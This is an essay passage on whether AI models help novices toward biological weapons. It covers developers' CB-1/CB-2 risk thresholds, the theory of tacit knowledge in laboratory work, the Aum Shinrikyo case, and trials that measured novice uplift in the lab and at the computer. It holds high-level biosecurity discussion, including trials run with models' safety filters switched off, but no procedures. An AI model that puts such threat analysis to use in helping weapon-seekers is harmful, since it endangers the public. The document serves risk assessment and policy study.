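The companies that make these models still take the risk seriously, even though the models' weights are fixed. Righetti quotes OpenAI's 2025 warning that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. That July, OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive proof that the system could help a novice do severe harm.

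Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. Both thresholds concern what a person could do with the model, and neither requires the model to learn during use.

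In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, but took protective measures against both dangers anyway, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the company's September conclusion about Mythos 5.1, which was the same, "with some uncertainty". In November the company again judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, fell short of CB-2. Anthropic states on its website that it also treats Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is outside the Mythos line, as having CB-1 capabilities.

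These ratings describe what a model could do, but most users can use it only with safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's filters block most biology research tasks and pass the requests to an older model, Opus 5. Anthropic would have little reason to add these restrictions if it thought that fixed weights made a model safe in anyone's hands.

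The finding that no model has reached CB-2 is harder to interpret because the wording of the threshold has changed. It used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people seeking novel weapons, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic acknowledged in the same report that its models may give such people significant uplift. AI could help a skilled person succeed without substituting for an expert, so the present wording could leave out much of what the reply is about. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the September finding, also points out that the judgement depends heavily on evaluations that take a great deal of human labour.

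In one of these evaluations, people with expertise work with the model. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave participants 16 hours to work on one of two scenarios, one concerning viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare-earth elements. Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have completed the task in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no team has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating how new a minor variation was. Mowshowitz agreed that the model fell short of CB-2, though he wanted Anthropic to say what result would have counted as reaching it. The teams handed in written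 reports, so the graders could judge whether a plan looked feasible but not whether the team could have carried it out.

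## The objection that advice alone does not make a skilled experimenter

The clumsy potter in the ten-causes example got good advice and still left half the faults unsolved, because the advice didn't improve the potter's manual skill. Many people who have worked in laboratories or studied weapons programmes think most beginners are in that position. They agree that the person does the learning, but they think people learn experimental work slowly and mostly from other people. On this view, the person's slow learning limits the danger, and the model's inability to learn hardly matters, because even a model that learned continually would be advising someone who couldn't carry out the advice.

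Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by failing repeatedly under someone with years of experience. She points out that written instructions have been available for decades, so finding them isn't the hard part. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, starts from the same premise, that an untrained person often lacks skill more than knowledge. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, write that getting information is usually an early stage of a biological attack, and that they knew of no study connecting it to later stages.

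### Polanyi and the laser builders

The idea of tacit knowledge in science comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. He summed it up by saying that we can know more than we can tell. As *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) explains, Polanyi thought that science depends on explicit methods and on know-how, traditions and unstated standards that scientists pick up from one another.

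The best-known example comes from the sociologist Harry Collins, who traced the spread of a new kind of gas laser in *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974). A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in early 1970. It was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had built one before could make the simpler version in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their members and later visited the North American laboratories that had passed on the technique.

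Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with access to unpublished reports. The laboratories that succeeded had all learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed. A language model is an adviser of that kind, though it was trained on the accounts of far more builders than any one person could read.

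Secrecy caused some of the difficulty. Scientists who felt they were competing answered visitors' questions truthfully and volunteered nothing, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about. But often the builders didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory handed out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be cut very precisely, which a second laboratory found impossible. A third filed the electrodes roughly to shape and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of those lasers worked.

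In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* (2021), Collins described how people working from the circuit diagram failed to get the laser to fire. They put a large, heavy component on the bench, as almost anyone would, which made the wire from it to the top electrode too long. People who had visited a working laboratory had seen the component held up close to the electrode on a metal frame.

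This knowledge was tacit in 1971 because people hadn't understood that the length of the wire mattered. The point takes one sentence to explain, and a model trained on the interview could now pass it on. Collins's finding is therefore strongest for new techniques and weaker for those people have been writing about for decades. He said that he had picked a field unusually well suited to his argument, and that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without help. Two European laboratories were no more than six months behind the Canadians with one version. An American university later set out to build a laser from an article that included scale drawings and part numbers, though it began by telephoning the authors.

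### What a visit can teach

Collins returned to the subject in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000), with a case in which the learners were already experts. They were physicists measuring the Q of sapphire crystals, a number that is higher the more slowly a crystal's vibrations die away. A team in Moscow had reported values of up to 400 million. For about twenty years nobody in the West could get above 50 million, and some suspected that the Russian figures were wrong.

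Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and one of the Russians then worked in Glasgow for a week. The Glasgow physicists still couldn't reproduce the result. He came back in the summer of 1999, and after another week they measured a Q of over 100 million.

The Glasgow team's leader thought the team had mainly learned patience. They used to work for a morning, get the same low figure several times and assume it was right. The Russian would go on for days, changing the set-up by tiny amounts, before he believed such a figure. He also knew which precautions could wait until the final measurement, so each trial took less time.

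Collins lists five kinds of knowledge that people can pass on by working together. The last column of the table applies his list to fixed models, which he wasn't writing about.

| Kind of knowledge | Why a written account lacks it | Example from pottery | What a fixed model might supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps it secret, or the journal has no room for it | A studio's private trick for drying handles | The trick, if anyone else has published it |
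| Mismatched salience | The expert doesn't think to mention it and the learner doesn't know to ask | A draught from the garage window | Questions about things that learners often leave out |
| Ostensive | People can show it, but words and pictures can't convey it | How damp the clay should feel | A rough description |
| Unrecognised | The expert does something important without noticing | A teacher's habit of turning each bowl as it dries | Little, unless records of many potters' work reveal the pattern |
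| Uncognizable | People can do it without knowing how | Following a teacher's half-finished sentences | Nothing that a learner could use as an instruction |

Models are most useful near the top of the table. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) makes a similar distinction, predicting that models will help with "weak" tacit knowledge, such as undocumented adjustments that somebody could put into words, but will make little difference to "somatic" knowledge, such as muscle memory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that AI can already provide "some kinds" of tacit knowledge, which most likely means the weak kind.

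OpenAI uses a multiple-choice test to measure what it calls tacit knowledge in its models. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), some answers are known only to people who have tried the procedure, and others require knowing people in the field. All the models tested scored above 63%, the score of a PhD expert at the 80th percentile, but none scored above the 80% that experts reached by consensus. Newer models may well do better, but a multiple-choice test can only include answers that somebody has put into words, so a high score is weak evidence about the lower rows of the table.

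Models might also find knowledge that the experts haven't recognised. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that models can infer the unstated rules behind experts' decisions and turn them into steps for novices. But the model needs a record of what the experts did. A potter's written decisions about glazes might provide one, but the finished bowl is usually the only record of how hard the potter's thumb pressed the wet clay.

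### Knowledge that belongs to a team

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, interviewed scientists, technicians and managers from the former American and Soviet programmes. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, a Georgetown University article, she criticises the idea that each new technology makes expertise less necessary. People have made this claim since the 1980s about technologies including synthetic biology and gene editing, and now make it about AI. She argues that the main obstacles were always building and keeping expertise, fitting the stages of work together, and adapting methods to a particular place.

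One of her examples is a Soviet anthrax weapon. The institute that designed it sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, but the staff there couldn't produce the weapon from them. The factory took five years to achieve production. Its staff learned what they were missing only when a team of the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to local conditions took three more years of experiments.

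In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes another Soviet facility, Vector, which recruited leading virologists in the 1970s. They needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced weapons scientists to train them. American veterans told her it took them about two decades to feel they knew enough. She recalls asking a former Soviet scientist whether terrorists could make such a weapon. He said it would be easy, but when she had him go through the stages one at a time, he kept adding things the group would have to know, until he decided it wasn't so simple.

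These are recollections, and they concern governments that wanted weapons fit for an army. Someone who wanted less might need less expertise. The Americans also had to discover much of what they knew, which normally takes longer than learning it from others. But both governments had laboratories, money and colleagues that a lone novice would lack, and they still took years.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley distinguishes personal knowledge from communal knowledge, which a team creates by working together and no single member fully has. When the team breaks up, its members keep their personal knowledge, but the communal knowledge tends to disappear. She adds that knowledge can also be stored in an organisation's habits and in how it divides work.

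Suppose three potters share a workshop, where one prepares the clay, one shapes the bowls and one runs the kiln. Over the years, the kiln operator has learned to heat the kiln more slowly after a busy week, when the bowls tend to be damp. The shaper has learned to make the bases thinner when the clay comes from a certain supplier. Each has adjusted to the others, partly without noticing, and if they separate, none of them can write down everything that made the workshop successful.

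Project memory, then, can be partly collective. A notebook holds only what its owner noticed and thought worth recording, and in a workshop like this one, much of the explanation lies in what the other two were doing. *Notes2Skills* (2026), which converts laboratory notebooks into guidance for AI agents, does not claim to recover expertise that the scientist never wrote down. According to Taber's (2013) review of his later work, Collins came to think that individuals draw on a significant kind of tacit knowledge located in society as a whole.

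A person working alone doesn't depend on knowledge spread across a team. The potter who shaped the bowl also dried and fired it, so no knowledge was lost between colleagues. But that potter had to learn all three jobs, and a weapon requires a wider range of skills than a bowl. A lone weapon-seeker's difficulty therefore lies more in covering a whole team's skills than in the risk of losing communal knowledge.

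*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* suggests that AI could lower the barrier of communal knowledge because a model can draw on many disciplines at once. But the paper uses "communal" for knowledge that comes from combining different fields, whereas Ben Ouagrham-Gormley means what a particular team has learned about its own work. A fixed model trained on texts about clay, shaping and kilns can explain how they generally affect one another, but it has no information about the damp bowls in this workshop unless somebody describes them.

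Secrecy makes the shortage of colleagues worse. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that hidden programmes suffer more from such problems because they restrict how knowledge spreads. Somebody with a criminal purpose can't easily ask an expert for help. A chatbot may be easier to approach, so models could matter more to such a person than to an ordinary student. But these conversations aren't necessarily private, since the company may detect and block the user.

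### What Aum Shinrikyo learned

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had money and years in which to learn. Olvera gives its estimated wealth as $1 billion and mentions doctors, engineers and microbiologists among its members. It tried to make biological and chemical weapons in the late 1980s and the 1990s. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) give the fullest account in *Aum Shinrikyo*, which draws on interviews with and letters from the cult's former leaders, some of them in prison in Tokyo.

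The cult did learn to make a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, and its sarin attacks in 1994 and 1995 killed about 20 people and injured thousands. Its biological attacks failed, and according to Fox News the researchers couldn't establish whether it had ever produced a deadly agent. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, concluded that if a group with such resources and motivation could fail, killing large numbers of people with biological weapons must be considerably harder than many had claimed.

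Expertise seems to be part of the explanation. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that the cult's leading biologist had trained in a different specialty from the one he needed. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the study, said that biological work requires a "hands-on feel", whereas trained chemists can rely more on written instructions. His team's rule of thumb was that chemists need weeks and biologists need months. The chemical and biological programmes had the same leader and the same need for secrecy, so those factors can't fully explain why one succeeded and the other failed. But the programmes had different staff, and we can't tell from a single group how much of the difference was due to the subject.

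The organisation also made learning harder. Senior members exaggerated their progress to please the cult's founder, Shoko Asahara. If a group records a failure as a success, it bases its next decision on something that didn't happen. Police pursuit was "remarkably lax", but even occasional action frightened the cult into shelving its programmes several times.

A model could have supplied some general knowledge of an unfamiliar specialty, but it couldn't have made the members report honestly to Asahara. If they had given the model the same exaggerated reports, its advice would have been worse. Someone working alone has nobody to impress but can still deceive themselves.

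People disagree about how reassuring the case should be. A reader with laboratory experience replied to Olvera that the cult had been exceptionally incompetent and that basic skills are enough for much of what she describes. Danzig and colleagues were struck by the cult's persistence and expected other terrorists to use trial and error too. Danzig compared this to Russian roulette, in which a run of harmless failures doesn't mean the next attempt will be harmless.

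### The case against a tacit barrier

Brent and McKelvey want to drop the assumption that biological weapons require tacit knowledge. By their definition, knowledge stops being tacit once someone has explained it. They divide the supposed barrier into separate abilities, such as carrying out a procedure or dealing with a problem, and argue that models can give guidance on each.

Brent and McKelvey's main example is the Norwegian ultranationalist who made an explosive in 2011. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, he had no scientific training, learned largely from online sources, and kept notes that were partly a record and partly a manual for others. Brent and McKelvey assert that his work was more complex than handling animal viruses in the laboratory. An earlier version of their paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025), refers to other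 people who succeeded at difficult technical tasks without formal expertise.

The case shows how much one person can learn alone, but it is weaker evidence that the work involved no tacit knowledge. The man's notes show that following instructions wasn't enough, because he also had to choose between alternatives and keep solving unexpected problems. He seems to have gained the judgement he needed by practising, much as the potter learned centring.

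He was also doing chemistry, where, according to Danzig, written instructions take a trained person further. A complicated procedure can still make its mistakes obvious, while a simple one may depend on judgements that beginners get wrong without realising it. One success also doesn't show how many people tried and gave up. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's examples have a similar weakness, because they come from large state programmes, which reveal little about what a persistent individual with a more modest aim could do.

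Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that some analysts define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as tips that better tools could put into words. She says that even perfect instructions don't give a person laboratory skills, and that a beginner can't tell when a model's advice is wrong. Brent and McKelvey could accept that instructions aren't skills and answer that good instructions help people practise. The two sides would then disagree mainly about how long the practice takes and whether a beginner can tell when it is going well.

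### Practice, teachers and photographs

Whether people can teach themselves a skill depends a good deal on how easily they can tell when they have failed. A working version of Collins's laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, so its builders always knew when they had failed, although they often didn't know why. In the sapphire experiment, poor technique produced a believable number that was too low, so the Glasgow physicists could mistake a failure for a finding. Collins also studied early attempts to detect gravitational waves, where scientists disagreed about whether a working detector should detect anything.

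A potter can see that a bowl has cracked, but a glaze that looks sound may develop fine cracks a year later. Centring suits solitary practice because the clay visibly wobbles, each attempt takes minutes, and another lump costs little. A skill is much harder to learn alone if mistakes appear only several steps later, or if a bad result looks like a good one. A teacher who has seen the right result can help. Other people become necessary when a project involves more skills than one person can learn and keep in practice.

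A model can tell a beginner how hard something is, which is an easily overlooked part of a teacher's job. Collins quotes a physicist who said that nobody would have the patience to get an older type of laser working without already knowing that it could work. Collins proposed that scientific papers report how many attempts a result took. If someone has published such figures, a model can pass them on, and a beginner who learns that forty failures are normal may not give up after ten.

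The beginner also has to believe the adviser. The Glasgow team once spent three weeks failing to get a high figure from a crystal the Russian had left them, and then he told them it was a poor crystal. They still trusted him, because they had watched him work and his suggestions had improved their results. A beginner can come to trust a model in a similar way if its suggestions keep working, but has no such record to rely on at the start, when they most need to know whether to persist.

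Photographs can show things the learner wouldn't think to mention. A written question about the failed laser would probably have left out where the heavy component was, but a photograph of the bench would have shown it. A model that had read Collins's explanation might then have noticed the long wire, as a visiting expert would. This method works for a fault that is visible in a still picture and that somebody has already described. It would have failed in 1971 because the explanation wasn't yet in the literature.

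Some judgements are harder to make from a picture. The thread that held the sapphire needed a little grease, and one of the Glasgow physicists could "sort of tell" from the mark it left whether there was enough. A model could be shown the same mark, but judging it would require knowing what the right amount looked like in that laboratory. Patel saw the same difficulty in the biologist's slides. The learner could send pictures of successes and failures for comparison, but only after having some successes.

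A photograph also leaves out touch and smell. Scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) said they relied on their senses to judge problems on the spot. One thought AI could help plan small parts of an experiment but not the whole, which depended on knowing the layout of the laboratory. These are opinions about the tools of the time, not tests of them. Olvera still considers tacit knowledge a real barrier but thinks AI can give live feedback on video of someone's technique. Sundaram, a researcher at Cambridge, asks whether more interactive instruction and automation might weaken the barrier.

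People can already learn some of what a teacher would show them from ordinary video. In the 2025 laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, novices with and without models rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The potter could watch a video to see how an expert's hands move, then send a model a photograph of their own bowl to get feedback that a video can't give. But the photograph wouldn't show how the potter's hands made the bowl, and the potter would still have to learn by practice how hard to press.

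## What novices learned in a laboratory with fixed models

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks trying to teach themselves molecular biology in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. About half of them could consult language models. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial to see whether the models helped. The results also bear on the dispute about tacit knowledge, because they show what beginners can pick up through practice alone and how much more they can do with an adviser that doesn't learn.

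### Eight weeks without a teacher

Most participants were undergraduates, about half of them in biology-related subjects. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and language models and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using language models. They could then attend 39 four-hour sessions, five days a week, for hourly pay and a completion bonus.

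Participants had five tasks. The warm-up was to measure tiny volumes of liquid accurately. The core sequence was growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The last task was to measure genetic material. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment, and choose materials from a list that included things they didn't need. They could try as often as they liked.

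Participants could not ask an expert for help. They could read online forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. Participants gained access to GPT-5 when OpenAI released it, about two weeks before the study ended.

The scientists who judged the results didn't know which participants had used a model. Participants handed in samples under code names, and staff shuffled the two groups' samples together before testing them. Earlier public studies of hands-on work had involved ten people or fewer, or had been much shorter.

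### Small differences and few successes

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The groups did not differ significantly on this measure, which the researchers had chosen in advance as their main one. The table adds the success rates for each task from Active Site's summary.

| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
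| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (P = 0.059). If models made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would occur by chance about 6% of the time, which narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a gap that meets the threshold. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average, and with fewer attempts. These results are not conclusive, because comparing several tasks makes it more likely that at least one gap is due to chance, but a modest benefit for this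 task seems likely.

The researchers also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. At every step except the final one of assembling DNA, the completion rate was higher in the model group than in the other group. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps in a task depend on one another. Anybody who completes the sixth step has already completed the first five, so a few extra people who start well can also raise a group's completion rates at later steps.

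The researchers combined the results of all five tasks, allowing for differences in task difficulty and participants' ability. They estimated that access to models made success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore that models helped modestly, but they may have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely. The researchers chose this analysis only after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than a test planned in advance.

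### What the forecasters expected

The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people would complete the core sequence without models and 40.4% would with them. A trial of about 150 people would very probably have detected a difference that large. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant nine or ten successes in the model group instead of about five. The main result is therefore good evidence against a huge benefit but weak evidence against a moderate one.

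Which group had more people complete both tasks depended partly on luck. The percentages in the table imply that 14 people with models produced the virus and 12 assembled the DNA, but only four did both. Without models, nine produced the virus, 14 assembled the DNA, and five did both. If two more people in the model group who succeeded at one task had also succeeded at the other, that group would have been ahead, six to five.

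Most experts had expected more from both groups. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast for completing the core sequence was 12% without models and 27% with them. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, while virologists predicted 30% and 40%.

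The virologists' high figure for people *without* models is surprising, since they know the work best. Perhaps they had forgotten how much they once had to learn, much as Collins's laser builders often didn't know which details mattered. But there were only 17 virologists, and Parry and colleagues caution that the differences between groups are uncertain.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That is a sensible change after one trial of novices using models that were out of date by the time the results appeared.

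### Skills people taught themselves

On the second day, so few participants could measure small volumes accurately that the researchers added an easier standard to let them move on. By the end, about four in five people in each group, with or without access to a model, had met the original standard. They had learned a manual skill by practising it, and having a model to consult made little difference.

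Growing cells is a more demanding test of the claim that people must learn laboratory skills from others. Beginners traditionally learn from a mentor how to keep everything sterile and judge by eye whether the cells are healthy, so the researchers expected the task to be difficult. Yet 42 of the 76 people without models succeeded using videos, written sources and repeated attempts, so a mentor is helpful but not necessary, at least for this skill.

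It probably helped that they could find out fairly soon whether an attempt had worked, and could start again without penalty. Videos may have helped too, since both groups found YouTube more useful than any single model.

The low success rates on the other tasks could reflect late starts or participants' choices about how to divide their time, and don't necessarily mean that novices couldn't teach themselves the skills. The researchers released tasks at different times, and participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could attempt the virus. Someone who first grew cells successfully in the sixth week had two weeks left for a harder task.

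Models seem to have helped most with growing cells and least with assembling DNA. On the usual view of tacit knowledge, we would expect the reverse, because an important part of the DNA task was choosing the right pieces and how to join them, which can be done at a computer and requires no manual skill.

### Bad plans and repeated attempts

The chat records help explain this. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but the models often recommended the wrong materials for the DNA task. Participants with models placed their first orders sooner than those without, but were no more likely to order the right things. Joe Torres, a senior author on the trial, said that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

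Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the model group's chats and notebooks to find out how much of the failure came from bad plans. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who ordered materials for the DNA task as having ordered the right ones, but only 12 went on to succeed. At first sight, these figures suggest that most of the failure came from poor manual skill and very little from bad plans.

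But many of the 56 had ordered several possible pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked which pieces each person used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven people used the wrong ones, and four more used the right ones with the wrong method. Twenty-nine people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original figures had suggested a success rate of about 21% among people with the right materials.

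The 41% may overstate the participants' manual skill. People who found a workable plan were probably abler or more careful than the rest, who might have failed at the bench even with a good one. This also doesn't show that the models made anyone worse off, since people without models succeeded about as often. Still, the finding weakens the claim that the trial demonstrated a barrier of tacit knowledge, because many people failed through a mistake in explicit knowledge, which a better fixed model could correct.

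These people could try as often as they liked, but 27 were still using the wrong pieces when they gave up or ran out of time. They may have improved at the manual work, but a wrong answer stated confidently can lead a person to practise the wrong thing.

Asking more questions didn't seem to help either. People in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, though some hardly used the models and the heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens. Heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Neither were people who uploaded more pictures, though four in ten never uploaded any. But participants chose how much to use the models, and those whose cells kept dying may have asked more questions, which could hide a real benefit.

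Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think the models had helped them less. Over the same period, people without models became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so weariness alone doesn't explain why people with models lost confidence in them.

The model users may have learned to recognise poor advice. But by the eighth week they had also moved on to harder tasks, where the models were less reliable. Or they may have become competent enough at the easier work to need less help. The survey answers can't separate these explanations, and people's impressions of how much a tool helped them are only a rough guide to how much it did.

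### How far a patient learner might get

The participants had 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work. They couldn't study the tasks or ask a model about them at home. Someone who spent a year on such a project would have many times as long, and could read about each failure before trying again. The trial therefore understates how much a patient novice could learn.

More time would also help people without models, so it wouldn't necessarily increase the uplift. In the example of the ten possible causes, the model helps a careful potter who can make only four bowls. If the potter can make ten, success is certain either way, and the model only saves time. The six days that participants saved on growing cells could be this kind of advantage. However, an early success might keep someone going who would otherwise have given up.

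Righetti, who was also a senior author of the trial, writes in a post for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that a trial like this measures a combination of what a model can do and how well people can use it. Many participants may have been slow to learn how to get good help, and four hours of training is not much. With months of use, a person might learn to send photographs, compare answers from several models and describe a failure more precisely. Other people might also build tools that make the same models more useful. He concludes that nobody yet knows whether trials like this overestimate or underestimate the effect of models in the real world.

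The work was easier than it would be for a novice working alone. The laboratory supplied all the equipment and materials, which a lone novice would have to obtain and set up. Staff tested participants' samples, and results for assembled DNA came back within a day, so nobody had to develop their own way of telling success from failure. Participants also didn't have to pay for failed attempts or hide what they were doing.

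The researchers had also broken the project into parts with clear goals. Participants didn't have to use the product of one task in the next, where an unnoticed fault might have ruined the result. Some tasks were also simpler than their real equivalents. So even the nine people who completed the core sequence had not shown that they could set up a laboratory and complete a whole project. Active Site adds that the virus was easier to make than influenza is thought to be. The models also had no safety filters, so they gave more information than most public ones would.

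Replacing the mid-2025 models with better ones would change the uplift directly, because only the group with access to them could benefit. The equipment and clear goals helped both groups, and it is hard to say which group they helped more. A novice who had to plan a whole project might get more from a model than these participants did, or might just have more opportunities to follow bad advice.

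### Help over hours at a computer

When novices worked entirely at a computer, models from the same period helped them much more. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy slightly more than tripled with models, from about 5% to just over 17%. The researchers describe people with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

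On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with models averaged 0.28, novices without them averaged 0.05, and experts using the internet averaged 0.22. The novices had much more time than the experts, who got 15 to 30 minutes per question, but this can't explain why novices with models outscored novices without them.

Participants recorded their best answer as they worked, every 30 minutes according to Scale AI, which led the study. On the three tests that the researchers also scored for partly correct answers, people with models were closer to the right answer than people without them at every checkpoint, so the models helped from early on. On most tests, scores with models also improved over time, while scores without them barely changed.

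The researchers had hoped to find out when the help from models levels off. People with models were still improving on most tests, so the overall results don't identify such a point or show what would happen over weeks. One exception was a long virology problem for which both groups received the most important published paper. People with models scored slightly lower than people without (0.53 against 0.58), and their scores fell a little as they worked. The difference could be due to chance, and a mistake in the instructions affected this task. But a model plausibly adds less when a person already has the right source, especially as the models had not received the paper.

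Participants were also too sure of themselves, though models made their confidence a somewhat better guide to the truth. When people with models said they were completely certain, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for people without models.

On many of the tests, the best model alone did better than novices who had help from models. On one molecular biology test, it scored 0.49, while the novices averaged 0.25. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. This seems to conflict with the results of the DNA task, but the models were right more often on these tests.

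The scores in the computer study don't show how much the participants learned, because they still had the models open when they answered. A participant might have submitted better answers every half hour by copying better replies. Participants in the laboratory couldn't copy their results, because they had to grow the cells themselves. This is one reason to give the smaller laboratory effect more weight as evidence about learning, even though the computer study had clearer results.

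### Newer models and trained people

Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, or one with trained participants. In September, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still relied on the mid-2025 trial for its randomised evidence about laboratory work. Hindustan Times reported in May that Active Site planned to publish a follow-up later in the year, but the results do not appear to be out.

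The first such trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Righetti would like a new trial about every six months. He thinks the first one established how well novices do without models, which would make it easier to interpret an uplift of, say, 15 percentage points in a later trial.

There is indirect evidence that a repeat would find more uplift. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they cope better with badly written questions. If all 60 people who ordered materials for the DNA task had received a workable plan, and 41% of them had carried it out, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That is 32% of the model group, compared with 18% of the people without models. This estimate is optimistic because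 it assumes that people with bad plans were as skilled as those with good ones. It also covers only one of the three tasks, and better advice about DNA wouldn't help anyone who couldn't do the other two.

The forecasters expected much less. After seeing the results, they predicted that 7% of people with models would complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. They did so before Rodriguez and colleagues published their analysis, which might have changed some of the forecasters' minds. Parry and colleagues also note that models' scores on written tests have tended to rise faster than forecasters expected.

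A model with better factual knowledge may still be poor at deciding what to try next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories. The agents received the evidence available at the time and chose the next step, and the researchers compared their choices with the laboratories'. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but seldom chose the right next one. The test was small and run by a company with an interest in the subject, and a laboratory's decision isn't always the only good one. But choosing what to try next is a large part of learning from a failed attempt, and a novice would depend on the model for that choice.

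The agents often did better after a one-sentence hint, which suggests they had the relevant knowledge but didn't apply it unprompted. A person with laboratory training may be able to supply that hint, while a novice generally can't. This fits Moulange's view that people with some expertise gain most. So far, though, the evidence about trained people comes from written plans. Hindustan Times reports that biologists with PhDs wrote plans with Anthropic's models, and every plan contained errors serious enough to make a real experiment fail. When an expert proposed an unworkable idea, the model often encouraged it. In a laboratory, the biologists might have noticed and corrected the errors, or they might have spent weeks on a bad idea, as the novices did.

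## Whether relying on an assistant makes people learn less

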